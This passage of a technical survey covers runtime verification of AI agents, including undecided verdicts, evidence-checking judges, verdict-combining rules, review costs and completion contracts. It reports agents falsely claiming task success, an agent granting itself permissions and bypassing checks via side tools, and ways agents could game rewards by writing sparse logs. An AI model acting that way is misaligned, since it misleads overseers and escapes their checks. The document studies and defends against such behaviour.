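Suppose a firm runs 10,000 checks a month on predicates like the regulatory ones, and each judge call costs one cent. If Claude Sonnet does the sorting, about 3,400 checks go to a judge, which costs 34 euros, and code wrongly decides about 740. If GPT-4o does it, the judge calls cost 82 euros and code wrongly decides about 40. Sonnet's sorting is cheaper overall only if each check that code wrongly decides costs the firm less than about 7 cents on average. That might be true for a formatting rule, but is unlikely for a rule about lending.

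Mistakes also accumulate within a rule, because the verifier has to handle every predicate in the rule correctly. If it sorts each predicate correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all the predicates right in a rule with five of them only 59% of the time.

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, in which the models may only nominate predicates for code. The verifier first attempts the predicates that all the models call decidable. For each one, a model writes the actual check, and COVER accepts it only if:

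1. it does more than hand the whole question back to a model as a single yes-or-no field;
2. it reads only fields that the agent cannot write;
3. its result changes when somebody alters those fields;
4. its result stays the same when the record is in different but equivalent words.

All other predicates go to a judge. An earlier version accepted a check if it agreed with a reference judge, and this did not work. Checks that agreed with the judge more often in trials also agreed more often on new cases, but their predicates were no more likely to be decidable. If the judge makes the same mistake as the models, it will agree with them.

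On regulatory text, agreement among the four models was a good filter. Of the 33 predicates they all called decidable, 32 were, but these made up only a fifth of the decidable predicates. On the agent's rules, the models agreed that 41 predicates were decidable and were wrong about seven. The four tests accepted 20 and were wrong about three, which raised precision only from 83% to 85% and halved the number of judge calls saved.

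Rhodes acknowledges that this misses the target set for the method. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only one of a rule's three clauses. The ban on fields that the agent writes is probably the most useful part, because a designer can apply it by hand.

### One N/A for two situations

There can also be many predicates that need a judge. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* that a New York City advice chatbot was subject to about 2,000 legal provisions, most of them irrelevant to any one question. Checking each provision with a separate model call would be slow and expensive.

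The VFM (Verifier Foundation Model) is a language model with four billion parameters that evaluates rules requiring judgement. It processes the agent's record once, then evaluates each criterion, written as a yes-or-no question, on a separate branch. The branches share the record but not each other's text, so adding a criterion never changes the verdict on another. For each criterion, the VFM outputs probabilities for YES, NO and N/A. On a single H100 graphics processor, it evaluates 1,000 criteria against a record of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds.

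The VFM returns N/A both when a criterion doesn't apply and when the log doesn't show whether it applies. For example, the criterion "Does the response disclose that it is AI-generated?" applies only when the reader is a consumer. It doesn't apply if one program sent the response to another, but it may apply if the log doesn't show who the reader was. An operator can ignore the first case but may need to investigate the second. Because both get the same label, the operator must either ignore both or search through hundreds of irrelevant rules for the few that need attention.

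Pitis and colleagues suggest checking the precondition as a separate criterion. If the criterion is "Is the reader a consumer?", NO would mean that the disclosure rule does not apply, and N/A would mean that the log does not show whether the reader is a consumer. This seems workable, but somebody has to write out every precondition, and the benchmarks do not measure how well it would work. In the two compliance tests that use N/A, all 444 such labels mean that a criterion does not apply. In a third test, on contracts, all 903 mean that the text does not settle the question. A model can therefore score well on each test without distinguishing the two cases.

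After extra training on each task, the VFM got 88.8% of its verdicts right on synthetic conversations under three sets of regulations, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4. The VFM had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from the training labels when each rule applies. In two fields that were not in its training data, the figures were 77.7% and 75.5%.

On 417 checks from 50 real calls about insurance benefits, the best version reached 87.0%, but the four-billion-parameter versions marked 19% to 26% of the actual violations as satisfied. Most of the VFM's false passes had a probability of at least 0.9. Having a person review the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts would raise the share of violating calls with at least one violation flagged only from 84.7% to 87.4%. The model is usually confident when it is wrong, so setting a threshold on these probabilities can't produce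 a reliable "undecided" verdict.

The VFM works better for choosing what a stronger judge should read. On DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with about 14 rules each, it reached an F1 score of 0.885 at detecting conversations with a violation. Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, reached 0.922 when given all the rules. When Gemma was given only the three rules that the VFM ranked as most likely broken, its score rose to 0.946, and the broken rule was always among the three. Pitis and colleagues recommend the VFM for monitoring and passing cases on, but advise against using it alone to enforce rules.

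### Sauron and its two verdicts

A judge can also go wrong by believing the agent. If the refund agent writes "confirmation sent", a judge that reads only this message may accept it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, a verifier in which a fact can support a verdict only after a separate check. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, the investigator, searches the trace and the final state of the environment, such as saved files. It submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of the evidence.
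2. Sauron retrieves the content from that location. Code compares simple claims with the stored value. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage fully supports it.
3. If the source does not exist or does not support the claim, Sauron returns the claim to the investigator with the reason.
4. The investigator proposes MET or UNMET for each criterion, and Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it.

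In one example, an agent says it has updated a spending report. The total for Amazon purchases is $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved. Both figures pass the check, and together they support a verdict of UNMET for the criterion that the two totals match.

A criterion with a word such as "all", "every" or "none" is MET only if the evidence covers the whole set. If the shop requires a confirmation for every refund in a session, three confirmed refunds are enough only if the evidence also shows that there were no others. An unsuccessful search does not prove that something is absent, since it may have covered only part of the log. When the investigator handles eight or more criteria together, a separate model call checks the coverage.

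Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four existing verifiers on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant, for which people had labelled 2,586 criteria. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 measures how well they found the unmet criteria.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the agent's final reply | F1 | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $298 |
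| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $235 |

In a second test, the researchers planted faults in 637 runs and kept a clean version of each. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf, when also given the full trace, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. Sauron also beat both competitors on TRAIL, a collection of real agent errors. With the same model, it cost two to three times as much as they did, because ruling out a type of error can require examining the whole trace.

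Removing the trace from Sauron lowered F1 by 0.15, and removing the check on claims lowered it by 0.03, so the check helps, but much less than having the right evidence. The check also cannot settle what a criterion means. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and in all but three of these cases the dispute was about how to interpret the criterion. In 48 of them, Sauron's interpretation was stricter than the human one. For R4, Sauron could establish what the customer complained about and what reason the agent recorded, but people might still disagree about whether the reason is adequate.

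Sauron has no third verdict. When the investigator reaches its limit on turns, tokens or time, it gets one last turn to decide based on the evidence already verified. Any criterion still open after that turn becomes UNMET, with a marker for missing evidence. The investigator must also use this marker, and add a note for human reviewers, when it cannot verify a criterion as written.

This policy is reasonable if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, the use Sanayei and colleagues have in mind. A reward must be a number, and under this policy an agent gains nothing from a task for which there is no evidence of success. The marker also distinguishes "shown to be unmet" from "not shown either way", so a program that reads it can restore the third verdict.

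A program that ignores the marker will blame the agent for gaps in the record. In Gao's experiment with incomplete retail records, nearly all of the failures that the raw checker reported were false. The effect of the default also depends on the criterion's wording. Sauron accepts criteria that describe bad behaviour, for which MET means that the behaviour occurred. An open case under R3 becomes UNMET either way, but it looks like a violation if the shop writes the rule as "no customer data left the company" and like a pass if it writes "the agent leaked customer data". An explicit "undecided" avoids this, because its negation is also "undecided".

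People labelled every criterion in Sauron's test MET or UNMET, and an abstention counted as an error whichever label was correct. Sauron's high scores therefore do not settle the question of a third verdict. A team that uses Sauron would do better to report the marked cases separately and convert them to UNMET only where a program needs a number.

### Code first, then a judge

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can return "uncertain", a verdict that is handled differently depending on its use. The system, FALCON, looks for security holes in programs that coding agents write. A language model writes attack scripts without stating the expected result, and FALCON runs each script against the program and records a trace. It discards scripts that produce false evidence, for example by replacing the function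 under attack with their own version.

FALCON then checks each trace in a fixed order. The first part, called the deterministic core, uses only code and returns:

- insecure, if the program crashed with a memory error or if one of 21 detectors finds the signs of a known weakness;
- secure, if a simple heuristic finds nothing suspicious;
- uncertain, otherwise.

The full version keeps the core's decided verdicts and sends only the uncertain traces to a language model. Judging a trace is easier than judging source code, because the model assesses one observed execution instead of having to imagine every possible one. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 88.0% on traces and 61.2% on source code.

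The shop could check R4 in the same way. Code would return "violated" for a blank reason and "uncertain" for any other, and the judge would read only the uncertain cases. Unlike FALCON's core, this code could never return "satisfied", because no simple test shows that a reason is adequate.

Le and colleagues use the full version for repair, where a coding model receives a description of each successful attack and revises its program. An uncertain verdict would waste a round, because the model would have nothing to fix. With GPT-5.4-mini on CWEval, a benchmark for secure code, five rounds raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests of both function and security from 61.3% to 86.6%. When the feedback came from a judge reading the source code, the share it rated secure rose by 16.0 points, but the hidden test results did not improve.

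For training, Le and colleagues use only the core. The security reward is 0 if the core finds the program insecure and 1 in every other case, including "uncertain" and "no evidence" (no valid attack script). They are concerned about false alarms, which may cause one unnecessary revision in repair but in training would repeatedly penalise correct code and teach the model to write over-defensive programs that work less well. With this reward, every penalty is based on an event that code has detected in a real execution. Models trained with it did better on hidden tests than models trained with a static analyser or a learned security score as the reward.

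The drawback is that unclear cases count as passes, so a model could in principle get the full reward by writing code that the attack scripts fail to exercise. The rule for combining traces is also lenient, because FALCON calls a program secure if it has at least one valid trace and none shows a violation. If only the core has run, all of those traces may be uncertain. FALCON would still call the program secure, while Kleene's "and" would leave it undecided.

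Sauron and FALCON thus give opposite rewards for the same lack of evidence. If the shop trains its refund agent on these verdicts, the better default depends on who writes the log, as it does with missing log entries. If the agent writes its own log and unclear cases earn a reward of 1, it would learn to record less.

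## Combining verdicts and deciding what the agent may do

After event 4, the shop has to decide whether its refund agent may continue. R1 is satisfied and R2 is pending. R3 is unverifiable because the log lacks the contents of the courier's file. For R4, a judge has now read the case and found the reason for the refund adequate.

Kleene's strong "and" combines these four verdicts into a single "undecided". The combined verdict should also show the operator why each undecided rule is undecided (R2 is pending, R3 has evidence missing). If the format allows only one reason, "evidence missing" is the safer choice. Waiting alone can satisfy the conjunction only if every undecided rule is pending, so an operator who saw only "pending" would wait for a confirmation that cannot settle R3.

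The combined verdict must be "violated" once any violation is established, even if other facts are missing. If the courier's file turns out to contain the customer's home address, the conjunction is violated although R2 is still pending. A verifier that checks for gaps first, like Ardur's, can miss this. The verdict should also list the open items, because the shop still owes the customer a confirmation after it has dealt with the leak, and "violated" alone would hide that.

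### What the tables miss

Kleene's tables never turn sound verdicts into an unsound one, but they lose information, because they ignore how the rules relate to each other.

The smallest example combines "a happens at some point" (F a) with "a never happens" (G ¬a). On the empty trace, each is inconclusive, so the table gives "undecided" for the two together. No run can satisfy both, so an LTL3 monitor for the whole formula F a ∧ G ¬a returns false before the first event. The table gives false only once a happens and violates G ¬a, so if a never happens, its verdict stays "undecided" throughout the run.

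Such a conflict can also arise mid-run. Suppose the shop adds a rule R5 that the agent must send no more messages once a customer asks it to stop. The agent issues a refund, and the customer asks this before the confirmation goes out. R2 now requires a message that R5 forbids. The agent has broken neither rule yet and could still keep either one, so separate monitors return "?" for both, but a monitor for the conjunction immediately returns false. The operator then knows that the agent cannot satisfy both rules and that someone has to change one of them or grant an exception.

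The joint monitor can't replace the separate ones, because it doesn't show which rule is at fault. It can also grow quickly, since combining four monitors with three states each can require up to 81 states. A reasonable compromise is one monitor per rule, plus a joint monitor for rules that concern the same event.

### Marking verdicts that rest on a heuristic

Kleene's tables treat R1 and R4 alike, although two log entries establish R1 and only a language model's assessment supports R4. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* describes a scheme that preserves this difference with four values: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The values come from RV-LTL, where a presumptive verdict is provisional because the run is not over. In this scheme, a presumptive verdict is one that came from a heuristic, such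 as a search for suspicious words. The scheme can use the values this way because all its rules concern the past or the present.

To combine verdicts, the verifier takes the most serious one in this order:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

R1 and R4 are presumably both satisfied, because a definite violation always prevails and a heuristic can never produce one on its own.

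A rule can also have guards, which are conditions that must hold before it applies. If any guard is false, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict comes from the rule's remaining checks. Adding a guard therefore never causes a new refusal, because a false guard gives "satisfied", the lowest value in the order, and a true guard changes nothing. Each decision includes its provenance, a list of the checks that determined the verdict and the guards that made the rule apply.

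The scheme counts a condition about an undefined fact as false, so when a guard's facts are missing, its rule doesn't apply and gets a definite "satisfied" verdict. For example, the rule "refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval" would pass whenever the log lacked the amount. The rule should instead stay undecided when its guard is unknown.

The scheme has no value for R2 either. The paper acknowledges that rules about the future would require two separate entries, one for the status of the rule and one for the reliability of the source. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

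| Rule | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | satisfied | code |
| R2 | undecided: pending | code |
| R3 | undecided: evidence missing | code |
| R4 | satisfied | judge |

The evaluation used simulated military planning agents. Three monitors checked where data and vehicles may go, the order and timing of actions, and the meaning of free text. In one scenario, an aircraft with protected medical status crosses the front line. This is lawful unless the aircraft carries ammunition, and only a free-text note in the cargo list mentions the ammunition on board. No single step breaks a rule, so the verifier has to combine all three kinds of evidence.

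Each of the two military domains had nine attacks and nine harmless runs. Each monitor alone missed seven attacks, and the best pair missed three. With all three monitors, blocking only definite violations stopped eight attacks, and the verifier referred the ninth to the operator. Blocking presumed violations as well stopped all nine. Neither policy refused a harmless run. The full system made no errors in 400 randomised runs per domain, but those runs were variations on seven patterns the researchers had designed.

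These results are better evidence about combining monitors than about presumptive values, since the outcome of only one attack in each domain depended on a presumptive verdict. The heuristic was also a fixed word list, which an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing.

### Sets of violations and unknowns

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, avoid squeezing everything into one value. Their framework covers agents that edit engineering designs and run simulations. The verifier keeps a set V of confirmed violations and a set U of required facts that are still unknown. The decision is:

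- negative, if V contains anything;
- unresolved, if V is empty and U is not;
- positive, if both are empty and the verifier has completed every check on a list fixed in advance.

For rules joined by "and", this gives the same decision as Kleene's table, but the sets also preserve the details. Once the home address is discovered, V contains the leak and U still contains the missing confirmation. The fixed list lets the framework count a missing check as an unknown. Otherwise, if nobody had installed a check for R3, V and U could both be empty, and the agent would seem to have passed.

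Wang and colleagues simulated the random loss of four required observations to measure how often this caution delays acceptable designs. When each observation had a 20% chance of being lost, the verifier held 55.5% of the acceptable designs and released all of them once the observations returned. It let no hazardous design through. When the researchers changed "unknown" to "pass" at the same rate of loss, 48 of 200 hazardous designs got through. With a 1% chance of loss, the verifier held 5% of acceptable designs, so reliable logging prevents most of the delays.

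Unknowns can also spread from one result to another. If the shop corrects an error in its price list, it has to find every refund that relied on the wrong price. The framework follows known dependencies to find results that are certainly affected, then also follows uncertain ones to find results that may be affected. In tests with 40% of the dependencies hidden, treating the hidden ones as absent missed about 62% of the affected results. Treating them as unknown missed none but left about three results per run unresolved.

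A combination rule can only act on violations that reach it. In one experiment, language-model agents designed metal brackets with real design software. The records for all 18 brackets that the agents committed showed that the mounting holes were no longer correct. But the code that passed these records to the verifier always reported a match, so the verifier never received this information. In one design, the centre of a hole lay at about 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. After the researchers repaired the code and replayed the same records, the verifier rejected all 18 designs.

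### From a verdict to an action

The reason attached to a verdict usually narrows down what the operator or the runtime should do next.

| Situation | Action | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are satisfied | Allow | The identity check came first, so the refund can go ahead |
| The proposed action would break a rule | Block it and return the reason | A refund before the identity check |
| A later event may settle the rule | Hold only what depends on that event | Keep the case open until the confirmation goes out |
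| Evidence is missing but obtainable | Gather evidence while the action waits | Open the courier's file |
| Reliable evidence shows that an action failed | Retry within a limit | The payment service reports that it paid nothing |
| The rule needs judgement, or sources conflict | Escalate to a person | The reason for the refund is doubtful |
| The agent has caused harm, or nobody can settle the question in time | Stop | The file with the home address has already gone out |

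Blocking works only if the verdict comes before the action. The shop's verifier checked R3 after the e-mail was sent, when it could only limit the damage. Before event 4, it could have held the e-mail and inspected the attachment, which was still on the shop's system.

Telling the agent why an action was blocked can help it find another way to complete its task. In a further test of the multi-aspect framework, a simple planning program had to deliver a casualty's medical record. If the verifier rejected the destination, the program tried another hospital, and if a permission was missing, the program requested it. Without the verifier, the program delivered the record in all 400 runs but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the verifier, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of runs. It still delivered the record in about four-fifths of the runs that included a refusal, and in the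 rest no permissible hospital was within reach.

The same study found ways around the verifier. Three tools could place a record somewhere without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could grant itself the permission a rule required. The researchers closed the first gap, and they closed the second by accepting permissions only from someone other than the agent. Similarly, a shop that requires an identity check before refunds would have to apply it to every tool that can move money.

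### Retrying after an unclear outcome

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to pay a customer 40 euros, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the agent asks again, the customer may receive the money twice, but if it doesn't, the customer may receive nothing.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, prove that a controller that cannot distinguish these situations cannot guarantee all three things the shop wants: no false claim of success, no double payment and eventual success. The controller has the same information in both situations, so it acts the same way in both. To succeed when the first payment failed, it must eventually pay again, but that same decision pays the customer twice if the first payment went through. The shop therefore needs more information, such as a payment record, or a payment service that recognises and ignores repeated requests.

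ADF-EA is a system from Huawei for agents that operate physical devices. For each intended effect, its verifier returns satisfied, unsatisfied, insufficient evidence or unknown. When the agent wants to repeat an action, the system decides as follows:

| What the system knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The last attempt is unresolved, and reliable evidence shows that it had no effect | Retry, if the device's contract permits it and retries remain |
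| The last attempt is unresolved, and the evidence is missing or insufficient | Observe again or stop |
| An earlier attempt worked, but its effect has since gone and the next step needs it | Repair by repeating the action, which does not use up a retry |
| The effect is still in place | Refuse the repetition as redundant |

An unresolved outcome takes precedence over repair, because otherwise an agent could avoid the retry limit by calling its second attempt a repair. Revising the plan or switching tools doesn't erase the unresolved outcome or restore used retries. The agent may declare a task complete only when valid evidence supports every required effect and no outcome remains unresolved.

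Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with their own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, on 17 scripted situations, 14 of which allowed the task to be completed. ADF-EA completed all 14 with adequate evidence and sent no improper commands. ToolGate completed nine and sent ten improper commands, while Verified Tool Calls completed 12 and sent 14 improper commands. The situations were simulated, with one run each and no language model. On six new combinations of tasks, both of the other methods completed all six. ADF-EA completed five and failed one because it wrongly required an action to establish a fact that was already true.

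In a small test with a language model, the rule about missing evidence kept agents from finishing their tasks in three household simulations. Each agent put an object into a container, but the system withheld the evidence that it had done so. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually stopped. The objects were in the right place, but the agents never got permission to close the containers.

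### A cost rule for undecided cases

When no further evidence is available, the shop can choose by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule. A missed violation costs 1,000, a wrongful block costs 20 and a review costs 5, all in euros. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the expected costs are:

- 1,000p for allowing the action;
- 20(1 − p) for blocking it;
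- 5 for sending it to review.

Allowing has a lower expected loss than reviewing if 1,000p < 5, which means p < 0.5%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing if 20(1 − p) < 5, which means p > 75%. Between these thresholds, reviewing has the lowest expected loss. If audits had found customer data in 3% of the files the agent sends to couriers, a file the verifier could not inspect would go to a reviewer.

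Without a reviewer, the shop should allow the action if 1,000p < 20(1 − p), so the single threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. At that probability, allowing and blocking both cost about 19.60 euros on average, so a perfect review is never worth more than that here.

The calculation is easy, but p is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 0.5% of cases, the shop would need about 600 audited cases with no violations. A judge's own probability is a poor substitute because a judge such as the VFM is usually confident even when it is wrong.

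Risks from several rules also add up. If an action has a 0.4% chance of breaking each of three rules, and each violation costs 1,000 euros, the expected loss is 12 euros. The action deserves a review, even though its risk on each rule is below the threshold. Averaging the risks would be a mistake, because an action with a 2% risk on one rule and none on four others would average 0.4% and go through.

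### Limits on human review

The thresholds assume that a competent reviewer is available at five euros per case. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, doubt that this holds for large deployments. They point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. Reviewing agents can also require specialist knowledge. If a bank's agent rejects a customer, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. The article is a commentary and gives no data on people reviewing AI agents, but the comparison with computer security is plausible.

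If a tired reviewer overlooks one violation in five, a review costs 5 + 200p. The lower threshold in the cost rule rises only from 0.5% to about 0.6%, but the upper one falls from 75% to about 7%. Blocking is now cheaper than review for most of the cases that the shop would have sent to a perfect reviewer.

If there are more cases than reviewers can handle, the shop has to choose which ones to review. A perfect review saves the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of the review. This saving peaks at 14.60 euros, when the violation probability is about 2%. At 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, it is only 5 euros because blocking is already fairly cheap. Sorting the queue by uncertainty would therefore put cases that save 5 euros ahead of cases that save 14.60 euros.

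Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to the harm they could do, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less attention than one that checks loan applications. They also suggest running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags. According to their article, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% this way. With this approach, the shop would check every attachment with code and send only unreadable or suspicious ones to a person.

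### Completion contracts

An agent also has to decide when it has finished, and it may be wrong about this even if every tool call succeeded. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, therefore give the decision to a separate program. Before the task starts, an operator writes a completion contract that contains a condition code can check, a deadline and a recovery policy. The program then observes the service from outside the agent's session. Its findings never enter the agent's context, and the agent's own report doesn't count as evidence. The verdict is:

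- Fulfilled, if an observation made by the deadline met the condition;
- Violated, if the program could read the service but no observation met the condition in time;
- NotDetermined, if it could not read enough to decide.

If the shop allowed ten minutes for a confirmation to reach the customer, the verdict would remain Violated when a confirmation arrived after eleven minutes. The record would show the late arrival separately, so the missed deadline would still be visible after a successful recovery.

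The experiment used a live service that stores files at several sites. Agents had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named site or delete one from every site, and the program checked the result every three seconds. Seven models each made eight runs per setting. In one setting, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds so no copy could arrive on time. The table shows how many of the 56 runs in each setting had a simpler check for whether a copy was complete that differed from the contract's verdict.

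| Basis for the decision | Normal: wrongly accepted | Normal: wrongly not accepted | Delayed: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 |
| Successful calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 47 |
| A judge reading the agent's record | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agents missed the deadline in 23 of the normal runs and claimed success in 21 of those. In 20 of the 21, the agent had checked something before reporting. Some agents ignored what they saw, and others mistook the start of a transfer for its completion. The judge avoided false acceptances mainly because it accepted very little. Checking the service once gave nearly perfect verdicts for copying, but wrongly accepted nine of 16 violations for deletion.

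When a contract is Violated, the program tries to determine whether the agent or the service caused the failure. If the agent never requested a valid transfer, the program calls the agent again with the correct target. If the agent made a valid request in time, the program waits for the service. In the delayed setting, 55 runs had a known cause. In 18 of them, the agent had made no valid request, so the program could not detect the delay. The program identified the cause correctly in the other 37. For failures without an artificial delay, its attribution agreed with a blinded assessment by the researchers in 28 of 39 cases.

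Orzechowski and colleagues then used the contract to control whether a run could end as complete. Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended as complete, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended explicitly marked as unverified. In the normal setting, 29 of the 56 successes came only after recovery, as did all 53 in the delayed setting. Waiting after every failure would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal runs, since waiting cannot complete a transfer that was never requested. For the two models with separate billing, the contracts raised model costs by 5% to 17%.

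The guarantee covers only what the condition checks. The program compared the size of the copied file with the expected size, so it would have accepted a corrupted copy of the right length. NotDetermined occurred in only one of the runs that the contracts controlled, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well that verdict works.

### Runtime Assurance Contracts

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) extends this kind of control to the whole task. A Runtime Assurance Contract sets out what the agent may do, which components it may use, who can review its actions and what evidence it must record. At each step, a policy chooses one of eight transitions: execute, verify, retry, switch to another component, escalate, defer, act or stop. "Execute" means running a component, for example to draft a refund, while "act" means releasing the result, such as sending the money.

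Each mandatory gate returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or ⊥ (unknown). The agent may act only if the policy selects "act" and every applicable gate returns 1. An unknown gate therefore blocks the action just as a failed one does, but the contract also determines what happens next:

| Gate | Passes if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The action is within the agent's authority, or a reviewer has approved it | Escalate, defer or stop |
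| Context | The information is fresh and traceable | Retry with new information |
| Evidence | The record is complete and has a valid source | Verify, and escalate if the consequences are serious |
| Eligibility | The component is suitable for the task | Switch or stop |
| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond in time | Defer or stop |
| Resolution | No earlier failure remains unresolved | Retry, escalate or stop |

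For a refund of 600 euros, the agent might first execute a draft. If the order record is a month old, the context gate fails and the agent retries with a new record. The amount then requires a manager's approval, so the policy escalates. If no manager can answer before the deadline, the policy defers the refund and keeps the case in a safe state, or stops. Silence never counts as approval. If a manager approves and the agent then changes the amount, the approval lapses, because it applies only to the version the manager saw. Once the agent reaches its retry limit, it can only escalate, defer or stop.

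Some systems add up weighted risk signals and refuse an action once the total reaches a threshold. One software vendor's published example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 (0.85 × 0.45) if the other signals are absent, so it passes. Zabolotnii proves that, with yes-or-no signals that each sometimes occur alone, such a score always agrees with separate gates, each refusing on its own signal, only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one signal is then enough to refuse the action, so a good result elsewhere can't compensate for it.

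The tests support this point but also show its limits. Of 87 constructed faults in coding agents' work, the gates let seven through at first and none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors on the same cases. A score using the vendor's weights and threshold let 80 through, but one with well-chosen settings matched the gates exactly. On 79 new faults, written by a language model that had not seen the detectors, the gates and the well-tuned score let the same 35 through. Some of those faults were outside the detectors' intended scope, but neither method can catch a fault that no detector signals.

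The contract's memory matters more in tasks with several steps. On 18 short scenarios, the full contract chose the expected transition every time. A version that used only the current gates was right in 12, one that kept old approvals after a change in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available in 16. Zabolotnii wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. In a later test with 72 attempts to merge code, a separately written program with the same rules and memory did exactly as well as the contract, so the test showed no advantage for the contract's design.

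## Degradation bounds on behaviour and on verification

A gate decides about one action at a time. Over a month with thousands of sessions, the shop also has to set two limits on how much imperfection it will accept. A limit on behaviour states how far the agent may fall short of its rules, for example "at most 0.5% of courier files contain customer data". A limit on verification states how much of that behaviour may go unchecked, for example "R3 stays undecided for at most 1% of courier files". The limit on behaviour is of little use without the limit on verification, because a shop that never records attachments will find no leaks even if there are some.

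### Falling short and recovering

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out a limit on behaviour called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which the first author had introduced in an earlier paper. A contract divides its rules into hard and soft ones. One breach of a hard rule breaks the contract, whereas the agent may break soft rules if it recovers soon enough. At each step t, the verifier computes C_hard(t) and C_soft(t), the shares of hard and soft rules that hold at that step. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if two conditions hold for sessions that start as the contract requires:

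- with probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step;
- with probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) is below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

Suppose the refund agent has ten soft rules about service, such as answering in the customer's language, and the shop chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3. The agent should then keep at least eight of the ten rules, and it has three steps to recover when it keeps fewer. One session has 20 steps:

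| Step | Soft rules kept | C_soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10–18 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 19 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.8 |

The first fall comes at step 6, so the agent has until step 9 to recover, and it does so just in time. The verdict on the soft condition is pending at steps 7 and 8, and would have become "violated" at step 9 without the recovery. The second fall comes at step 19, but the session ends at step 20, so the agent has one step to recover instead of three, and it only just reaches 0.8. A fall at step 20 would have violated the condition immediately.

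This session meets the soft condition. The contract requires at least 95% of sessions to meet the soft condition and at least 95% to meet the hard condition. Different sessions may fail each condition, so the contract guarantees only that at least 90% of sessions meet both.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that some descriptions confuse the soft condition with the much stronger promise that C_soft never falls more than δ below 1. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent breaks all ten soft rules for three steps, keeps eight of them for one step, and repeats this cycle five times. It spends 15 of the 20 steps below the threshold, and its average soft compliance is 20%, but it meets the condition because each fall ends within three steps. The numbers δ and k limit how long a single fall lasts, so a shop that also cares about the depth or number of falls has to limit those separately.

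The definition also doesn't cover undecided checks. C_hard counts the rules that are true, so after event 4 the verifier has to count R3 as broken or leave it out.

Papers also define the three numbers p, δ and k differently. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, treat 1 − δ as a statistical confidence level and k as the number of steps in a window. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, requires the satisfaction rate over k consecutive observations to exceed p while a drift score stays below δ. A contract that specifies (0.95, 0.2, 3) therefore needs to define what each number means.

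### The drift score

The drift score measures how far an agent has moved from its normal conduct, on a scale from 0 to 1:

D(t) = 0.6 · D_compliance(t) + 0.4 · D_distribution(t)

The weights are defaults the shop can change. D_compliance is the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking. D_distribution is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent mix of actions, P, and the mix in a reference session, Q. It equals ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, D_distribution is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common.

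At step 7 of the example, the agent breaks four of ten equally weighted rules, so D_compliance is 0.4. Suppose half of the actions in the reference session were look-ups and half were messages, while the agent's recent actions were all look-ups. D_distribution is then about 0.31, and the drift score is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36.

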